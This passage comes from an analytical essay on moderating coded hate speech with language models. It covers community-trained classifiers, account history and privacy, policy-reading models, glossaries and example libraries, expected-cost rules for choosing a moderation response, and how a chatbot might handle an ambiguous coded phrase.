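|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
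| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), trained on the communities' comments | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

ModernBERT, a small text model, reached an average of 0.74 when the researchers trained a separate copy for each community. A paragraph about a community therefore seems to be a poor substitute for examples of what its members like. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports a similar weakness in enforcement, where general-purpose models were only moderately accurate and struggled with rules specific to one community.

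Upvotes measure approval, though, and members of an extremist forum approve of hate. A platform can use a community's data to learn what a word usually means there, but it still needs its own rule about what to allow.

### Account history and the privacy objection

A post's meaning can depend on who wrote it, as the annotators of reclaimed slurs showed when they imagined different authors. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model the author's username, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts along with the content.

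An invented case shows how much one such fact can do. Suppose that 10% of the people who use a word mean it as a code, and that 60% of those people follow a known extremist account, compared with 5% of everyone else. If an author follows the account, the chance that they mean the code is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.57$$

The chance that the post is hostile has risen from 10% to 57%, which seems a good reason to have someone review it. But if the platform removed every such post automatically, 43% of the removals would affect people who meant nothing hostile, many of them journalists, researchers and people who follow extremists to argue with them. The objection about guilt by association is therefore a strong one.

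The privacy objection is at least as strong. To recognise a reclaimed term, a platform would often need to know the author's ethnicity or sexual orientation. If it inferred these from people's posts to prevent wrongful removals, it would create a record of which users are gay, for example. If that record leaked or a government demanded it, the damage could be far greater than that of the removals.

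The evidence that account data improves detection is mixed, which makes these drawbacks harder to accept. In Alharthi and colleagues' tests, account features alone gave F1 scores of only 0.17 to 0.34, and adding them to the other inputs changed the score by at most 0.02 in either direction. However, those features described the person *receiving* the reply, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from the history of the reply's author. An earlier cyberbullying study that Alharthi and colleagues review found that a user's past comments improved detection.

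A reasonable compromise is to give the classifier the thread first, then information the author chose to display, such as the "I am a transphobe" profile in the Polish case. Older posts could help decide which reports human moderators read first, without counting as proof of what the new post means. Platforms could also let users state that they are using a term about themselves, although some hostile users would lie.

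### Policies that a model reads each time

A trained classifier stores what it has learned in numerical weights, so to change how it treats one word, a developer has to collect labelled examples, retrain the model and check that nothing else has broken. A policy-reading model such as gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't need retraining when the rules change, because it receives them as text alongside each post. If someone adds a sentence about "goyslop" to the rules, the model can apply it to the next post. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this as allowing "seamless updates", though Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that people still need time to write and test the new wording.

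Reading the policy every time takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI says its safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total in some recent launches.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested models on several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model was right under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the company's internal version 52.2%. Scores on this test can be much lower than a model's accuracy on each policy. If there were five policies (the report doesn't give the number) and errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would produce a score of about 47%.

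*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, to see whether they follow a policy that differs from what they learned in training. One altered policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information about a sensitive topic unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow these policies, but on average they changed about 5%. Removing the original policy barely affected their accuracy, which suggests that they had mostly been applying the standard of safety they learned in training.

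Most of the models could follow instructions, since they made no mistakes under an absurd policy that banned only ball sports. The models also changed more than twice as many verdicts under the altered policies when the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2". Changing the labels takes little effort, but nobody has shown that it works for coded language. Alloula and colleagues also warn that a more adaptable model is more vulnerable to wrong information.

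For coded language, adding a prohibition is probably easier than adding an exception. Explaining that a phrase attacks Jews is consistent with what the model already classifies as unsafe, but allowing gay users to call each other a slur contradicts its training.

### Do language models apply written rules evenly?

In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, which settle in advance what is illegal, from standards, such as a ban on reckless driving, which someone has to interpret in each case. They argue that Facebook's hate-speech policy became more like a set of rules over the years, while language models enforce such policies more like standards. A model in effect generates "rules by the millions", tiny distinctions that users can't read and regulators can't check.

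Neumann and colleagues add that a model also receives instructions from its developer, which take priority over the platform's policy. These instructions may partly contradict a rule that a moderator thinks is firm.

People also apply rules unevenly. For example, about 40 reviewers misjudged the Knin cartoon. A platform can test a model much more thoroughly than a workforce, by running each new version of a policy on the same few thousand labelled posts before it takes effect. The test posts should include plenty of innocent uses, since a revision that catches more hostile posts may also flag more harmless ones, such as recipes. Larger models may need less of this testing. *The Gray Area* (2026) tried eleven ways of prompting six models to predict Reddit moderators' decisions and found that the wording mattered less as models got bigger.

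I would not rely on the model's written reasoning as the check, however tempting that is. 

OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret.

### Glossaries and example libraries

Context can also come from a language model, in addition to policies that define what is prohibited and glossaries that define terms. Brook and Markov had Gemini 2.0 Flash write background notes on 21,480 tweets, then gave a small classifier both the tweets and the notes. F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75, and by up to 6 points in a similar test on misogynistic memes. But F1 fell to 0.71 when the model rewrote each tweet to include the background, and to 0.70 when Wikipedia summaries replaced the notes.

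Notes of this kind can't explain a code that is new to the model, so a person has to write the definition. Alloula and colleagues tested such definitions on 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. The definitions raised the models' F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. Some cheaper models became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Qwen3 got slightly worse. Definitions meant for other prompts did little harm, which matters because a platform's glossary will sometimes supply the wrong entry. On prompts in four other languages, definitions of regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because the models could already interpret most of them.

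Instead of definitions, a system can look up labelled examples, as the meme detectors did. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, describe a system of this kind that Meta built for requests to AI image generators:

1. The system converts the new request into an embedding.
2. It finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones in a library, each with a short explanation.
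3. A language model reads the request and the four examples and gives a probability that the request is unsafe.

Changes to the library take effect within minutes to hours, whereas retraining usually takes days to weeks. On an unfamiliar dataset, adding 1,691 examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.229 to 0.791 (a perfect score is 1). The new examples came from the same sources as the test data, so this is roughly the improvement a platform could expect after someone had collected good examples of a new problem.

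Chen and colleagues also swapped every label in the library to test whether the model would follow the new labels. It changed its classification of 99.49% of the safe requests but only 12.29% of the unsafe ones, a difference they attribute to the model's earlier safety training. This matches the problem with written policies. If a moderator adds friendly uses of a reclaimed slur to the library, the model may still flag them. None of the test requests were coded hate speech, though, so the percentages could be quite different for a phrase that the model doesn't already classify as unsafe.

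### Someone still has to notice the code

A glossary or library of examples contains a code only after someone adds it. Until then, a search for examples similar to a "goyslop" post would probably return ordinary complaints about junk food, which might make the system more confident that the post is harmless.

A glossary mainly shortens the delay between noticing a code and being able to detect it. In the earlier example, a platform needed an average of 12.5 weeks to update its classifier, including two weeks to notice the code. If writing and testing a glossary entry takes two days, the total falls to 16 days. For a hashtag that users replace after eight weeks, the entry would be in force for 40 of the 56 days. Most of the remaining delay is the time before anyone notices the code, which discovery tools and reports from targeted communities could reduce.

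Publishing the glossary might also spread the codes. Some readers will learn new insults, and people who already use them will learn that moderators have found them. Neumann and colleagues report that some moderators don't want to disclose their prompts for this reason, and Meta gives a similar reason for keeping its lists of symbols private.

Codes spread without glossaries. TikTok users taught one another far-right codes in the comments under a single video, and wellness creators helped popularise "goyslop". Nobody appears to have measured how many people learn a code from a glossary and then use it, so the size of this risk is unknown. The harm from secrecy is more certain, because users can't follow or challenge a rule they can't read.

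A platform could publish the meaning of established codes, with examples of innocent use, while keeping its newest entries and exact detection examples private for a few months. Independent auditors could check the private part. Waiting seems sensible when only a few hundred people know a code, but keeping a widely known code such as "88" secret would protect almost nobody.

### Review by people who know the community

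People with local knowledge can recognise an allusion that isn't in any glossary and ask one another when they're unsure. Neumann and colleagues argue that AI should only assist such people, partly because a language model can't take responsibility for a decision. They also worry that volunteer moderators who stop applying their community's rules will lose the expertise to revise them.

But there aren't nearly enough experts to review every flagged post. In the earlier example of a general platform, the classifier flagged 114,000 of a million uses of one word. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. A post can also do most of its harm before anyone reviews it.

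Experts can save time by working on cases that affect many others. In an hour, an expert might settle 60 individual posts, or write a glossary entry with ten hostile and ten innocent examples that could improve thousands of later decisions. The platform would still need to send some posts to experts, especially appeals and posts on which its models disagree. Jury learning could estimate how a chosen group would judge the posts experts don't review.

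Local knowledge also helps only if the rules let reviewers act on it, which Meta's apparently didn't in the Knin case.

### Choosing the response with the lowest expected cost

Even with all this help, a platform will often be unsure what a post means. It can still choose sensibly between removing the post, limiting its reach, sending it to a person and leaving it up. Let $p$ be the probability that the post is hostile, $H$ the harm it would do if it were hostile and stayed up, and $W$ the cost of wrongly removing a harmless post. The expected costs are:

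$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Leave up:}\quad & pH \\
\text{Limit reach:}\quad & \lambda pH + \mu(1-p)W \\
\text{Send to a person:}\quad & C + \delta pH + \varepsilon(1-p)W \\
\text{Remove:}\quad & (1-p)W
\end{aligned}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of a review, $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are the shares of the harm that still happen under each response, and $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are the shares of the cost of a wrongful removal that fall on harmless authors. The platform picks the response with the lowest cost. The audience-harm formula could be used to calculate $H$ if its inputs could be measured.

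Take the invented post "The cosmopolitan elite have run this country for long enough". Suppose that $W$ is 10 and a review costs 2. Limiting reach leaves half of the harm and costs a harmless author 20% as much as removal. With a review, 20% of the harm still happens because of delays and mistakes, and the reviewer wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts. All of these numbers are illustrative:

| Where the post appears | $p$ | $H$ | Leave up | Limit reach | Send to a person | Remove |
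|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics discussion group | 0.05 | 10 | **0.5** | 2.15 | 3.05 | 9.5 |
| General politics page | 0.40 | 10 | 4.0 | **3.2** | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Comments under a synagogue's holiday greeting | 0.50 | 20 | 10.0 | 6.0 | **4.5** | 5.0 |
| Channel that shares antisemitic cartoons | 0.90 | 20 | 18.0 | 9.2 | 5.7 | **1.0** |

The same sentence gets four different responses because the setting changes both what the author probably meant and how much harm the post would do. A different audience alone can change the response. If the politics page had more vulnerable readers and $H$ doubled to 20, with $p$ still at 0.40, sending the post to a person would have the lowest expected loss, at 4.2.

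The result also depends on how fast the reviewers work. If 60% of the harm happened before they finished, reviewing the synagogue comment would have a cost of 8.5, which is higher than the cost of removing it. The platform could instead hide the comment until a reviewer had read it.

A rule like this can justify removing a post that is probably innocent, as it does on the politics page once $H$ passes 42.5. A platform that wanted to silence someone would only have to claim that the possible harm was enormous. It therefore makes sense to require a minimum probability for removal, whatever the estimated harm, and to tell authors when the platform limits their reach so that they can appeal. The platform also needs a reliable estimate of $p$, which a classifier's raw score usually doesn't provide.

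### The matching choices for a chatbot

A chatbot can answer, answer and explain the code, ask about the user's purpose, or decline. Suppose a user wants a flyer complaining that the town council serves "the cosmopolitan elite" instead of residents. The user may have picked up the phrase from a speech without knowing its history. The chatbot could write the flyer about "wealthy developers", if that is who the user means, and explain that some readers take the original phrase as code for Jews. This gives an innocent user a better flyer without supplying the slogan to a hostile one.

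If the user wants the phrase itself and the chatbot can't tell why, it can ask. Answering takes an honest user a few seconds, but a hostile user can lie, so asking helps most when the answer would change what the chatbot writes, as it would for a cocktail bar or a training handout for moderators. Declining makes sense if the user has already said that the flyer is meant to turn neighbours against a Jewish councillor.

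The audience also matters. The chatbot can discuss the phrase freely with someone preparing a history lesson, but it should be more careful with text for a flyer that will go to the whole town, because most readers won't see the explanation that came with it.
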